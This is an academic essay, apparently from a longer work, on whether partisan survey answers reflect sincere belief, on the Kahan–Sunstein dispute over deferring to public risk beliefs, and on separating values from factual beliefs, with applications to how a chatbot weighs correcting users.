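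Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used a wider range of methods to test whether people believed Trump's baseless claim that fraud cost him the 2020 election. They ran four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with a total of 13,897 completed questionnaires. Before the question, some participants read a request to answer honestly, and others also read a warning that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe in order to say something good or bad about a politician. Another test let participants first say how much fraud there had been or whether electing Joe Biden was the wrong decision, so that anyone who would have used the fraud question to vent such feelings no longer needed to.

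The list experiment let people report a belief without openly admitting to it. One group saw four statements, including "I voted in the election" and "I did not know where to vote", and reported only how many they agreed with. Another group did the same with a list that added the statement that Biden won only because of fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46, so about 28 per cent of the whole sample must have agreed with the added statement, although nobody can tell which people did.

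Finally, Graham and Yair offered bets. In late November 2020, when Trump was promising to overturn the result, they asked people who would be president on 21 January. They then let them choose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win if it was Trump and one that could win if it was Biden. In July 2021 they offered a $500 draw on the rumour that evidence of fraud would put Trump back in office by the end of August. These are the results for Republicans:

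| Test | What it measured | Ordinary question | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty | Average belief in decisive fraud, from 0 to 1 | 0.404 | 0.399 |
| Request and warning | The same | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| Saying first how much fraud there was | The same | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Saying first whether electing Biden was wrong | The same | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| List experiment | Share who agreed that Biden won only through fraud | 55.0% | 52.7% |
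| Bet, November 2020 | Share who backed Trump to be president in January | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Bet, July 2021 | Share who backed Trump to return by the end of August | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Only the November bet produced a statistically significant change. It suggests that about a fifth of the Republicans who predicted a Trump victory didn't expect one. Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who endorses the fraud claim seems to believe it.

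Some of these tests are weaker than they look. The list experiment has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it could have missed a fair amount of insincerity. In the July survey, about 8 per cent of Democrats also predicted Trump's return, whether or not money was at stake, and probably few of them meant it. If careless clicking was as common among Republicans, it would account for about half of their 14.9 per cent, and money has little effect on people who aren't reading the question. The participants also weren't a random sample of Americans, because they came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Still, the seven tests share few weaknesses, and together they found very little insincerity.

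But people can sincerely endorse a claim without being sure of it. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim chose "definitely" and about half chose "probably". Most of those who said "definitely" said so again in a second survey, which is unusual. In *Measuring Misperceptions*, Graham finds that people who give a false answer with moderate or low certainty are usually guessing almost blindly.

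### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Malka and Adelman reviewed twelve articles with evidence on expressive responding and noticed that payment had worked best where the parties already disagreed little. The main experiments of 2015 started from gaps of 9 to 15 points, on statistics that people seldom argue about. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later asked about current disputes, such as whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by only about a third on average. On questions about COVID-19, payment didn't reduce the gaps. Prior and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern in their economic questions. When they added Bush's name, the effect of payment and appeals fell by about half, although this drop could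 have been due to chance.

This makes sense if people have more remembered opinions to draw on when a dispute gets a lot of public attention. Hardly anyone has heard a false figure for the federal debt from people they trust, but many Republicans have heard for years that elections are crooked.

The results of payment are also hard to interpret because participants earn the money by giving the answer that the researcher will mark as correct, even if they don't believe it. A Republican who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can report the official number, take the $2 and still think the figures are fake. Berinsky raised this objection, which is one reason he didn't use payment. Bullock and Gabriel Lenz think it unlikely to explain the results of studies in which the true answers favour each party equally often. Malka and Adelman accept that it may partly explain the result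 for one question, about unemployment under Obama, where payment for correct answers reduced the gap from 36.6 to 23.4 per cent of the scale. Accuracy gives some indication of what the money did. Payment raised correct answers from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent among Prior and colleagues' participants, but it did not make Bullock and colleagues' participants more accurate.

Graham and Yair's bets avoid the problem because what happens on 21 January doesn't depend on any researcher's opinion. But a bet tests a prediction, and a person could be sure that fraud decided the election and also sure that the courts would do nothing about it.

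Malka and Adelman object, more radically, that we may learn less about a person from an answer given for money than from one given for free. Prior and colleagues had called their results good news for democracy, since voters who know the truth can act on it in private. But outside the laboratory, people aren't paid for accuracy, and they can lose friends by defying their own side. When Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews paid people for correct answers to political questions, the gap between the parties was about 5 points if each person's own answer decided the payment, and about 13 points if the group voted and the majority's answer decided it, as in an election. People who accept an unwelcome fact can still protect their loyalties in other ways. In Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood's experiments, partisans who correctly read an unwelcome table then dismissed the study behind it. In Martin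 Bisgaard's experiments, people accepted bad economic news about their own party's government but decided that the government wasn't responsible.

### Cheering, creeds and signals

Several philosophers doubt that people who make such claims must either believe them or be lying. Michael Hannon's view is closest to the idea of expressive responding. His *Political Disagreement or Partisan Badmouthing?* (2021) argues that much of what looks like factual disagreement between partisans is cheering for one side or insulting the other. A football fan who shouts that the referee is blind means it as an insult, not a medical claim. Perhaps people who say "Obama is a Muslim" or "Bush knew about 9/11" are also insulting a politician rather than stating what they believe.

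The photographs fit this account well, but the rumours don't. Both rumours are among the most insulting of political claims, yet Berinsky found no sign that people who endorsed them were insincere. Some people also risk prison by acting on such claims, which suggests that they believe them. In December 2016 a man who had read that a Washington pizza restaurant was holding children captive drove there from North Carolina and fired a rifle inside. He found no children and went to prison. Many of those who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had gone to Washington because they thought someone was stealing an election, and they also went to prison. On the other side of politics, Greenpeace activists in England let the police arrest them in 1999 for cutting down a trial crop of genetically modified maize that they considered a danger to the countryside.

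Hannon could answer that such people are rare. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes this point about the pizza restaurant story. Most people who endorsed it did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, which is not what we would expect if they believed children were being held captive there. But people often fail to act on sincere beliefs. Many who are convinced that global warming is dangerous still fly on holiday. Inaction is therefore only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe a claim, although making sacrifices to act on it is good evidence that they do.

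The best large-scale behavioural evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Malka and Adelman describe a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who tracked the phones of millions of Americans and found that people in Republican-voting counties kept their distance from others notably less than those in Democratic-voting ones, even after allowing for other likely differences. In the team's survey, Democrats predicted more COVID-19 cases than Republicans did, and paying respondents for accuracy didn't narrow the gap. Democrats lost money and company by staying at home, and Republicans exposed themselves to the virus by going out. County figures can't show what any one person believed, and some people may just have copied their neighbours, but cheering for one's party is a poor explanation on its own for behaviour on this scale.

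Neil Van Leeuwen offers a middle position. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014) and the book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), he separates factual beliefs from an attitude he calls credence. A factual belief, such as that a shop shuts at six, guides what people do in every setting, and they drop it if they find the shop open at seven. A credence is partly chosen, guides behavior mainly in settings that call for it, and resists ordinary evidence. It also helps show who belongs to the group. Van Leeuwen writes mainly about religion, but the idea applies easily to politics. A man might say with feeling at a rally that the county's election officials are criminals, then phone the same officials on Monday to ask where he should vote.

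Personal sacrifice is less of a problem for Van Leeuwen than for Hannon, since people have died for their religions. But if people will go to prison for a credence, it guides action about as firmly as a belief does, and it becomes unclear what the new term adds. Neil Levy, another philosopher, objects that ordinary factual beliefs also guide behaviour unevenly. Smokers know that smoking kills, and no one proposes a special attitude to explain why they keep smoking.

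Eric Funkhouser thinks the person really does believe the claim. In *Beliefs as Signals* (2017), he argues that some beliefs function to show other people something about the believer, such as which side they can be counted on to take, as well as or instead of tracking the world, as beliefs usually do. Although other people can't see a belief directly, holding it plausibly works better than merely asserting it, because sincere people are more convincing than liars and don't have to keep track of a pretence. On this account, giving something up for the cause strengthens the signal because it makes the person easier to trust.

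But a signal needs an audience, so Funkhouser's account has most difficulty explaining people who accept a loss or risk that nobody in their group will ever see, such as someone who skips a vaccine and tells no one. Graham and Yair's bettors are a mild example. They gave up a chance of $500 in an anonymous survey, where backing Trump's return could not impress their friends. A defender of the account could say that a belief formed for an audience persists when the audience has gone. That may be right, but by then the person behaves like anyone else who is mistaken.

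### What a chatbot can tell from the text

A chatbot usually can't show people photographs or offer them money to test whether they believe a claim. It has only their messages, and people who believe the claim write much the same messages as people who are only cheering for their side. Both groups use forceful wording, so it is weak evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio near 1 in Bayes' theorem. Calling a claim "a fact" also adds little evidence. Reichman University's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes a 2018 Pew Research Center study in which Americans were more likely to class a statement as fact if they agreed with it.

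Asking a user directly whether they believe a claim may not help much. IGCC's *American endorsement of conspiracy theories is smaller than you think* reports that strong ideologues show more acquiescence bias than other people, meaning they are more likely to agree with whatever statement a survey puts forward. A user who answers "yes" to "Do you really think the election was rigged?" may be showing the same bias. The user's plans are more informative. Someone who says that crime is at a record high and then asks which locks to buy, or whether to sell the house, probably believes it.

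The chatbot will often have to answer without knowing, so the costs of the two possible mistakes matter. Correcting someone who was only cheering is tactless, like the eye test for the referee. The user may feel patronised and go elsewhere. Humouring someone who believes the claim leaves them with a false belief and adds an apparently independent voice in its favour, and they may then refuse a vaccine or threaten an election official. Let *p* be the probability that the user believes the claim, *c* the cost of needlessly correcting a cheerer and *h* the cost of humouring a believer. Correcting is the better choice when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, that is, when

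*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If humouring a believer is four times as bad as correcting a cheerer, the chatbot should correct whenever the chance of sincere belief is above one in five. For the claim about the 2020 election, that chance is far higher in Graham and Yair's results. The formula depends on a correction doing the believer some good, which it may not if the believer is very committed. But the formula probably gives too little weight to the benefit for people who are only guessing. They have no firm belief to defend, and they may well be the majority of those who give false answers in surveys.

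Whether a statement expresses a sincere belief, and whether it needs correcting, depends on the claim and the setting. A user who writes that their senator is a lizard almost certainly does not mean it literally, and someone drafting a comic speech does not need every exaggeration corrected.

Another reason not to play along is that users post screenshots. A stranger who sees a chatbot agree that murders are at a record high can't know that the person who asked was joking or letting off steam. Some cheerers may also want to mislead. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people knowingly give wrong answers in surveys because they hope to influence public opinion. Carl, who trusted what others told him about murders, could have got his starting odds from such people.

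## Whether factual beliefs tied to identity deserve deference

Many people who insist on a politically charged claim seem to believe it, and some of them are wrong. In 2006, a group of American legal scholars and psychologists argued in the Harvard Law Review that a belief about danger can deserve weight in a democracy even when experts reject it, because it expresses the values of the people who hold it. If this argument is right, a chatbot has a principled reason to defer to a user who says that crime is at a record high or that nuclear power is the deadliest energy source.

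They were writing about regulators, who make binding rules, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. But both have to decide what to do when someone's conviction conflicts with the evidence, and regulators have faced the problem for much longer.

### The dispute over public fears

The dispute began with *Laws of Fear* (2005) by the law professor Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Sunstein thought ordinary people misjudge danger in predictable ways. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. When an outcome is frightening enough, they largely ignore how likely it is. He therefore wanted politically insulated experts to decide what to regulate, using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's benefits and harms in money. He wrote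 that governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that he had overlooked cultural cognition. If the public merely lacked the experts' skill, it would disagree with them more or less as a body. On guns, climate change and nuclear power, however, one part of the public disagrees with another, and so do some of the experts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

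1. People judge an activity to be dangerous or safe partly by whether restricting it would affirm or insult their vision of a good society.
2. Their beliefs about risk therefore express their values.
3. In a democracy, citizens' values should guide the law, and experts have no special authority over values.
4. Officials who dismiss a belief about risk as an error also dismiss the values it expresses.
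5. So officials who do this override citizens' visions of a good society, even if they think they are only correcting the facts.

Sunstein's answer appeared in the same volume. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, argued that cultural cognition is a product of "bounded rationality", the ordinary limits of human reasoning, and not an alternative to it. His argument has this shape:

1. Cultural cognition produces beliefs about facts, such as how many lives a gun law would save.
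2. It does so because people copy those around them and let their moral views influence their factual ones.
3. A belief about a fact can be false whatever caused it and whatever it expresses.
4. People who ask for protection want measures that really protect them.
5. So officials should follow people's values but need not follow their factual mistakes.

He says of officials that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact", a line that the Cultural Cognition Project quotes.

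Kahan spent much of the next decade attacking Sunstein's second premise. He reported that the people most inclined to careful reasoning were also the most polarised, which would be odd if polarisation came from mental shortcuts. The failed replications of his numeracy experiment make that finding less secure. But Sunstein's argument doesn't really depend on the premise, because careful reasoning can still lead to a false belief. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) also separate the question of how such beliefs form from whether they deserve deference. They deny that bounded rationality explains cultural cognition, but when they ask whether the resulting beliefs should guide the law, they answer only "sometimes".

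The weak point in Kahan's argument is the fourth premise. A belief can express a value in the sense that the value helped to cause it, or that other people recognise it as a sign of the value. In either case, someone can deny the belief without denying the value. Suppose regulators ban a pesticide, as an environmental group had demanded, but announce that the chemical is harmless and the ban is meant to help small farms. According to the fourth premise, they have dismissed the group's values by rejecting its belief about the chemical. But the group got the ban it wanted, for a reason that many of its members would share.

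Kahan and colleagues expect that people who learned of their factual error would usually keep the same policy preference and defend it by their values. This goes beyond the evidence for cultural cognition, which concerns how people weigh facts, not what they would do once they accepted them. If it were true, it would also weaken the case for deference. A conservative might oppose limits on a factory's emissions because he thinks the emissions are harmless. If he came to accept that they were poisoning the neighbours and still opposed any limit, his view would be much harder to respect, because the factual belief had made it look reasonable. Likewise, an environmentalist who accepted that the emissions were harmless but still wanted to ban them would be restricting a harmless business because she dislikes industry.

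Kahan offers a deeper defence of public fears in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. He draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgements of value. Grief, for example, is an accurate response to the death of someone the mourner valued. Kahan thinks fear similarly helps people see which position on a risk fits what they care about. This is a good reason to listen to frightened people, but grief is accurate only if the person has died. If a woman mourns her brother because a caller mistakenly told her he had died, her grief shows how much she loves him, and her friends should tell her that he is alive.

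Sunstein's argument has a different weakness, because even if governments may ignore factual errors, it doesn't follow that experts using cost-benefit analysis should make the decisions. Suppose the evidence puts each person's yearly risk of death from a pesticide between one in two million and one in a million. In a country of 300 million people, that is between 150 and 300 deaths a year. If a ban would be worthwhile at 300 deaths but not at 150, the evidence can't settle whether to ban the pesticide, and people can disagree about the ban without making a factual error.

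Cost-benefit analysis also involves value judgements. Analysts often infer the value of safety from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Some survey respondents refuse to put a price on safety, and analysts usually discard their answers. Experts can get the facts wrong too. Sunstein's earlier book *Risk and Reason* concluded that risk regulations typically kill more people than they save, partly because they make people poorer. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that no controlled experiment or statistical analysis supported this causal assumption.

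Mistaken fears may also deserve a response because fear itself does harm. Chang (2004) discusses the European Union's ban on importing meat from hormone-treated animals. Many Europeans feared this meat more than experts thought they should. If education can't remove a fear, he argues, a rule that reduces the feared risk has some benefit, since people worry less and stop changing their behaviour to avoid it. This gives regulators a reason to act without agreeing that the meat is dangerous. Acting on such fears could also reward anyone who stirs up fear to get a rule passed, so it probably works best as a last resort.

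Sunstein has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a false belief should count as true because it expresses a value. But Kahan is right that experts can pass off value judgements as facts. A chatbot would do this if it told a user that crime has fallen "so there is no need for more police".

### If facts stand in for values

Kahan also saw that his argument could be used against deference. If a belief about risk expresses a partisan vision of society, a government that acts on that belief may be imposing the vision on everyone else.

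Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, suggests that people who favour traditional hierarchies want laws against drugs and promiscuous sex more because such laws mark certain people as deviant than because they fear the effects on public health. Egalitarians, he suggests, want stricter gun laws more because they find the social meaning of guns abhorrent than because they are convinced the laws would save lives. A liberal state is supposed to avoid endorsing either side's way of life, so popular beliefs about risk, even if they are not irrational, might be a bad guide to law because they are sometimes unjust.

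This leads Kahan to defend his opponent, Sunstein, on the grounds that the dry language of costs and benefits hides the cultural conflict, and so may stop each new regulation from becoming a victory for one way of life over another. Kahan wonders whether this was Sunstein's "secret ambition", but says he is very uncertain and ambivalent about the idea. He and Slovic also conceded in their rejoinder that they would have overstated their position if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

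Technical language may not calm the conflict, though. Gosman (2018), writing about oil and gas pipeline regulation, argues that faith in technocratic decisions has hidden a political struggle over risk without resolving it, and recommends public deliberation instead. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive illiberalism & expressive overdetermination … a fragment*, Kahan says that citizens hear even value-free justifications as partisan. He proposes "expressive overdetermination", designing and explaining policies so that people with opposing worldviews can each find their values affirmed.

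One of his examples is French abortion law, which allowed abortion only in an emergency but let the woman herself declare that there was one. Opponents of abortion could read the law as recognising that it is a grave matter, while supporters got access to it. But anyone who seriously objected to abortions outside emergencies gained very little. Affirming people's values can make a policy or a fact easier to accept, but it can also be a way to get their agreement while giving them only words.

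Unlike a parliament, which has to pass one gun law for everyone, a chatbot could tell a conservative that gun bans increase crime and a liberal that they reduce it, without imposing either view on the other. But the two may later meet at a public hearing about a proposed ban. Each will have what looks like independent confirmation of their belief, and they will find it harder to agree on a policy than if the chatbot had told both of them how uncertain the evidence is.

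### Public reason and disputed science

Liberal philosophers have a more general theory of what people who disagree about values owe each other in argument. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how a state can legitimately use force over citizens who disagree about religion and the good life. His answer was public reason, the idea that officials and citizens should settle fundamental political questions using considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept. A constitution could not rest on one church's scripture, for example. Public reason does allow appeals to common sense, and to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial".

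Rawls doesn't specify who has to disagree before a conclusion counts as controversial. If disagreement among the public is enough, anyone with a large enough advertising budget can disqualify a finding by making the public doubt it. American tobacco companies spent decades trying to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer. Campaigners have also kept the safety of genetically modified food in public dispute. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88 per cent of scientists in a large American scientific society considered such food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. Neither the campaign nor the survey shows whether the food is safe.

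The alternative is to count only disagreement among scientists, but then a citizen who distrusts scientists may ask why their agreement should bind her. In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016), Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel question whether Rawls's account of public reason can justify the special status it gives to science. Their earlier *Social Epistemic Liberalism and the Problem of Deep Epistemic Disagreements* (2015) concerns people who disagree about both what is true and how to find out. If one person dates rocks by radioactive decay and another by the book of Genesis, more data about radioactive decay won't settle their dispute.

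This leaves Rawls with an awkward choice about whether to count people who believe the Genesis account of creation as "reasonable" citizens. If he does, geology is no more acceptable to all reasonable citizens than scripture is. If he doesn't, he assumes the authority of science without justifying it to those who reject it.

Cristóbal Bellolio takes the opposing side in *Science as Public Reason* (2018), arguing that scientific findings keep their public character even when many citizens resist them. Elizabeth Anderson gives what is probably the most useful argument for this view in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that ordinary people can judge whom to trust without understanding the science, by checking who has relevant training, who has a record of dishonesty and whether most specialists agree. People of all politics use similar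 tests to choose a surgeon or a mechanic. Her tests won't satisfy someone who thinks the universities and journals are all corrupt, but most disputes about crime or energy don't involve such total distrust.

A further argument is that leaving out a disputed finding isn't neutral either. Suppose a government ignores climate science because many voters reject it, and sets no limit on emissions. That policy makes sense only if warming is less dangerous than the science suggests, an assumption at least as controversial as the finding the government ignored. If controversy made a factual assumption illegitimate, it would be illegitimate both to limit emissions and to leave them unlimited, yet the government has to do one or the other.

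Political controversy alone therefore shouldn't disqualify a finding. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel may be right that no argument for science will satisfy everyone, but no argument for an alternative will either. A chatbot also needs less justification than Rawls demanded of governments, because it can't fine or imprison users who reject its answer, and it can show them the evidence and let them decide. Unlike a government, it can sometimes decline to answer, though a user who asks whether vaccines cause autism may take a refusal as a hint that they do.

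### Why the origin of a belief does not refute it

A belief can be true even if group identity explains why someone holds it. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis mocked it in his 1941 essay *Bulverism*, in which the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. This is true even if the father argues out of male pride, but the mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy decides that he need not prove an opponent wrong if he can explain how the opponent became so silly.

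A belief isn't false just because it stems from a person's morals or group. According to the philosophical paper *Climate Change and Cultural Cognition*, people who favour the death penalty on moral grounds tend to believe that it deters crime, and people who oppose it on moral grounds tend to believe that it doesn't. If a moral or group origin made a belief false, both beliefs would be false. But one of them must be true, so their origin can't show which side is right.

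People often get correct beliefs from their political group too. In 2016 Pew found that 79 per cent of liberal Democrats, but only 15 per cent of conservative Republicans, thought that human activity was warming the planet. Those liberals were right, but most of them had probably not studied how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Many believed it because people they trusted did. Conservatives who say that nuclear power kills fewer people per unit of electricity than coal are also right, though many may have learned it from politicians they like without looking at the figures.

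Trusting one's group is also often a sensible way to learn. Kahan notes in the Cultural Cognition Project post that people depend on cultural cues to learn what their society collectively knows. No one can personally check the evidence on antibiotics, bridges and the age of the earth. A liberal who trusts her friends about the climate benefits because their views come from climatologists by way of journalists. Their views on nuclear power may come from a campaign leaflet, and she may not be able to tell the difference.

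Bayes' theorem shows how much the origin of a belief matters. Suppose a man would say that murders had risen whether or not they had, because everyone in his group says so. His statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If police records and hospital data had put the odds at 9 to 1 that murders had risen, the odds are still 9 to 1 after he speaks. Learning his motive removes any weight we had given his word, but it is not evidence that murders fell. His statement would count against the claim only if his group were more likely to say such things when they were false.

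Discovering that a belief is tied to your group identity can be a good reason to reconsider it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that people of his generation who studied philosophy at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, admitted that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This suggests that he should check whether his reasons would have convinced him elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the Oxford view was wrong. A chatbot could encourage users to make the same check, as long as it does so for beliefs it considers correct as well as those it considers mistaken.

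### Respecting a person without endorsing a claim

None of this shows that correction is always respectful. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguishes thinking highly of someone's qualities from giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person. Everyone is owed the second kind of respect, whether or not their beliefs are true. A court, for example, can protect a protester's right to carry a placard without agreeing with what is on it. Defenders of correction can similarly distinguish respecting users from endorsing their claims, but there are at least four serious arguments that this distinction is not enough.

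One argument for deference appeals to autonomy. Adults are entitled to make up their own minds about politics, and a user who asks not to hear "the official line" has chosen what to read. But the right to decide doesn't include a right to have others confirm the beliefs behind the decision. A surgeon should accept a patient's refusal of an operation, but she shouldn't agree with him that his tumour is harmless, because hiding the relevant facts would leave him less able to run his own life.

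A surgeon should stop talking about a tumour once the patient has understood and made a decision. People can reasonably decline information, as many do with genetic tests, and someone who wants help with the wording of a speech may not want a discussion of each statistic in it. Respect for autonomy therefore limits how often and at what length a chatbot should correct people, but it gives the chatbot no reason to say that a false claim is true.

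Distrust of experts is sometimes justified. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public that masks were not effective against the coronavirus, and about five weeks later federal officials recommended face coverings. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Officials restricted the sale of sheep and expected the problem to last about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hills were largely peat. The farmers knew their land far better than the scientists did and had good reason to resent being ignored.

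A chatbot respects someone with this kind of history by admitting the institution's failure, asking what the person knows and looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the institution they distrust. A user who thinks the police manipulate crime figures might accept hospital records. One source's failure doesn't show that the opposite of what it says is true, so it gives no reason to endorse the user's claim. But this approach works only if independent evidence exists. If most of what the chatbot knows about the subject comes from the distrusted institution's publications, it can't offer an independent opinion and should say so.

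It is also condescending to tell someone that they believe a claim only to fit in with their friends, because it treats them as a patient rather than a partner in an argument. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson called this the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. A chatbot can easily avoid this by discussing the murder figures rather than the user's motives.

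Deference doesn't avoid this objection. If a chatbot lets a false claim pass because it takes the claim to express a need for belonging, it has made the same judgement about the user's motives without telling them. Correcting people at least assumes that they care about the truth and can follow an argument. The objection does apply to separating the fact from the value behind it, because the chatbot then has to say what that value is. "I understand that you're worried about safety" may sound patronising to someone who was asking about statistics. It is often better to ask what the user is concerned about, or to correct the claim and stop there.

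The argument from power is the hardest to answer. A librarian's bad answer misleads one reader, and other libraries may do better, but a popular chatbot may give the same bad answer to millions of people. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently. If a million voters take a crime figure from the same system, their agreement is little more evidence for the figure than the system's answer alone. People might therefore prefer such a system to stay out of political disputes altogether.

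Respect for users partly addresses the concern about a chatbot's political influence. People can find a chatbot's mistakes more easily if it shows its evidence and how certain it is, and it has less influence over how they vote if it leaves value judgements to them. Deferring to users' beliefs would not remove that influence either. A system that agrees with millions of people about their false beliefs also influences politics, and makes them less likely to discover their mistakes.

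But treating each user well does not make the company that runs the system accountable to them. Voters can remove a government that appoints bad regulators, and courts can overturn a regulator's decision. Users can only switch to another chatbot, which may have learned from much the same text. Even if a company is right about every fact, people can reasonably object that nobody authorised it to decide which facts count as settled for everyone else.

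## Separating what a person wants from what they believe

If people are the authority on their own values but not on the facts, anyone responding to a political demand has to work out which parts of it come from values and which from beliefs. This is seldom clear from the demand itself. A resident who demands more night patrols may care about crime more than most people do, or may care about it as much as everyone else but greatly overestimate what patrols achieve.

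### How belief and value combine

In the simplest case, a measure has one main effect and an agreed cost, and a person's support for it is

support = believed effect × value per unit − cost.

Suppose night patrols would cost a city 100, in a unit that lets residents compare spending with crimes prevented. Dan thinks the patrols would prevent 500 crimes a year and values preventing each one at 1, so he supports them, at a net value of +400. Eva thinks they would prevent only 100 crimes but values preventing each one at 5, so her net value is also +400. Good evidence then indicates that the patrols would prevent 50 crimes a year.

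| | Believed effect | Value per crime | Support now | Support if the effect is 50 | Smallest effect worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 500 | 1 | +400 | −50 | 100 |
| Eva | 100 | 5 | +400 | +150 | 20 |

Dan has been demanding something that he would oppose, on his own values, if he knew the facts. Eva also overestimated the effect, but correcting her only weakens her support. A chatbot would be wrong to dismiss Eva's demand as misinformation, or to take Dan's as proof of how much he cares about crime.

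You can't tell Dan and Eva apart by how strongly they want the patrols, because support of +400 fits any value per crime and expected number of crimes prevented whose product is 500. A strong preference is usually a reason to take a wish seriously, but Dan's strong wish for patrols comes from a moderate wish for less crime and a large factual error. He and Eva differ in how many crimes the patrols would have to prevent to be worth paying for, which is the cost divided by the value per crime. A chatbot could find this out by asking whether the patrols would still be worth it if they prevented 50 crimes.

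The same calculation applies to an environmentalist who wants a nuclear power station closed because she thinks this would save ten lives a year. If coal replaced it and the smoke killed forty people a year, closing it would kill more people than it saved, and valuing each life more highly would only strengthen the case against closure. Her fear of a catastrophe could still be a separate reason to close it.

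Real demands are harder to separate into wants and beliefs. A policy's downside also involves both, since someone who worries about patrols stopping innocent people has a belief about how often this would happen and a view of how bad it is. The evidence may also give too wide a range to settle the question, as with the pesticide whose risk was uncertain. And some people want a policy for what it stands for, as Kahan suspected of many supporters of gun control and of drug laws. Adding a fixed amount to the sum would represent this, and if the amount were large enough, no finding about crime would change the person's mind.

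### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists faced a version of this problem when they tried to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Most of them accepted the Pareto principle, which assumes so little that it seems hard to dispute. It holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue against it with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, although either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. For a man who thinks he will win with probability *p*, the duel is worth

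*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) = 6*p* − 5,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Both men want to fight, and in the example each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. They can't both be right. They also want opposite outcomes, and they agree on the duel only because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should. Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that society should forbid the duel, only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour it.

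The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which he wrote in 1997, gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will end, and welcomes this. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it.

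Mongin argues that the organisation should not count this agreement as a case for building. A bare preference gives no one else a reason to act, so any weight the agreement has must come from the reasons behind it, and those reasons conflict. He assumes throughout that people are perfectly rational. The problem comes from how reasons are spread across the group, so better individual reasoning would not remove it.

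Support for police body cameras could be of this kind. Some people want cameras because they expect the footage to clear officers of false accusations, and others because they expect it to expose brutality. But many on both sides may also want to know what happened, even if the footage contradicts their expectations, and to that extent they do agree. A poll that asked only whether people supported cameras would not distinguish between these reasons.

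One proposed repair is to count an agreement only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) defend a condition of this sort in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade between people with incompatible beliefs suggests that at least one of them is mistaken. The duel fails this test because no single set of beliefs can give both men a chance of winning above 5/6. Dan and Eva's agreement passes, because both would be right to want the patrols if they prevented 500 crimes. But Dan's support depends on that number, which is false, and only evidence about patrols can show that.

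Separating belief from value does not remove every hidden conflict either. In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. Two groups agree on all the facts and support the bridge, but for opposite reasons. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life destroyed and put up with poor people becoming more comfortable, while the "sentimentalists" want to help the poor and put up with the loss of tradition.

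### Why averaging does not help

A fair-minded official who tries to avoid these problems by averaging everyone's beliefs, averaging everyone's values and then choosing the best option can still go wrong. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* shows how, using an example adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between options *x* and *y*, whose results depend on which of two situations they are in.

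| | Chance of situation 1 | *x* in situations 1 and 2 | *y* in situations 1 and 2 | Expected value of *x* | Expected value of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
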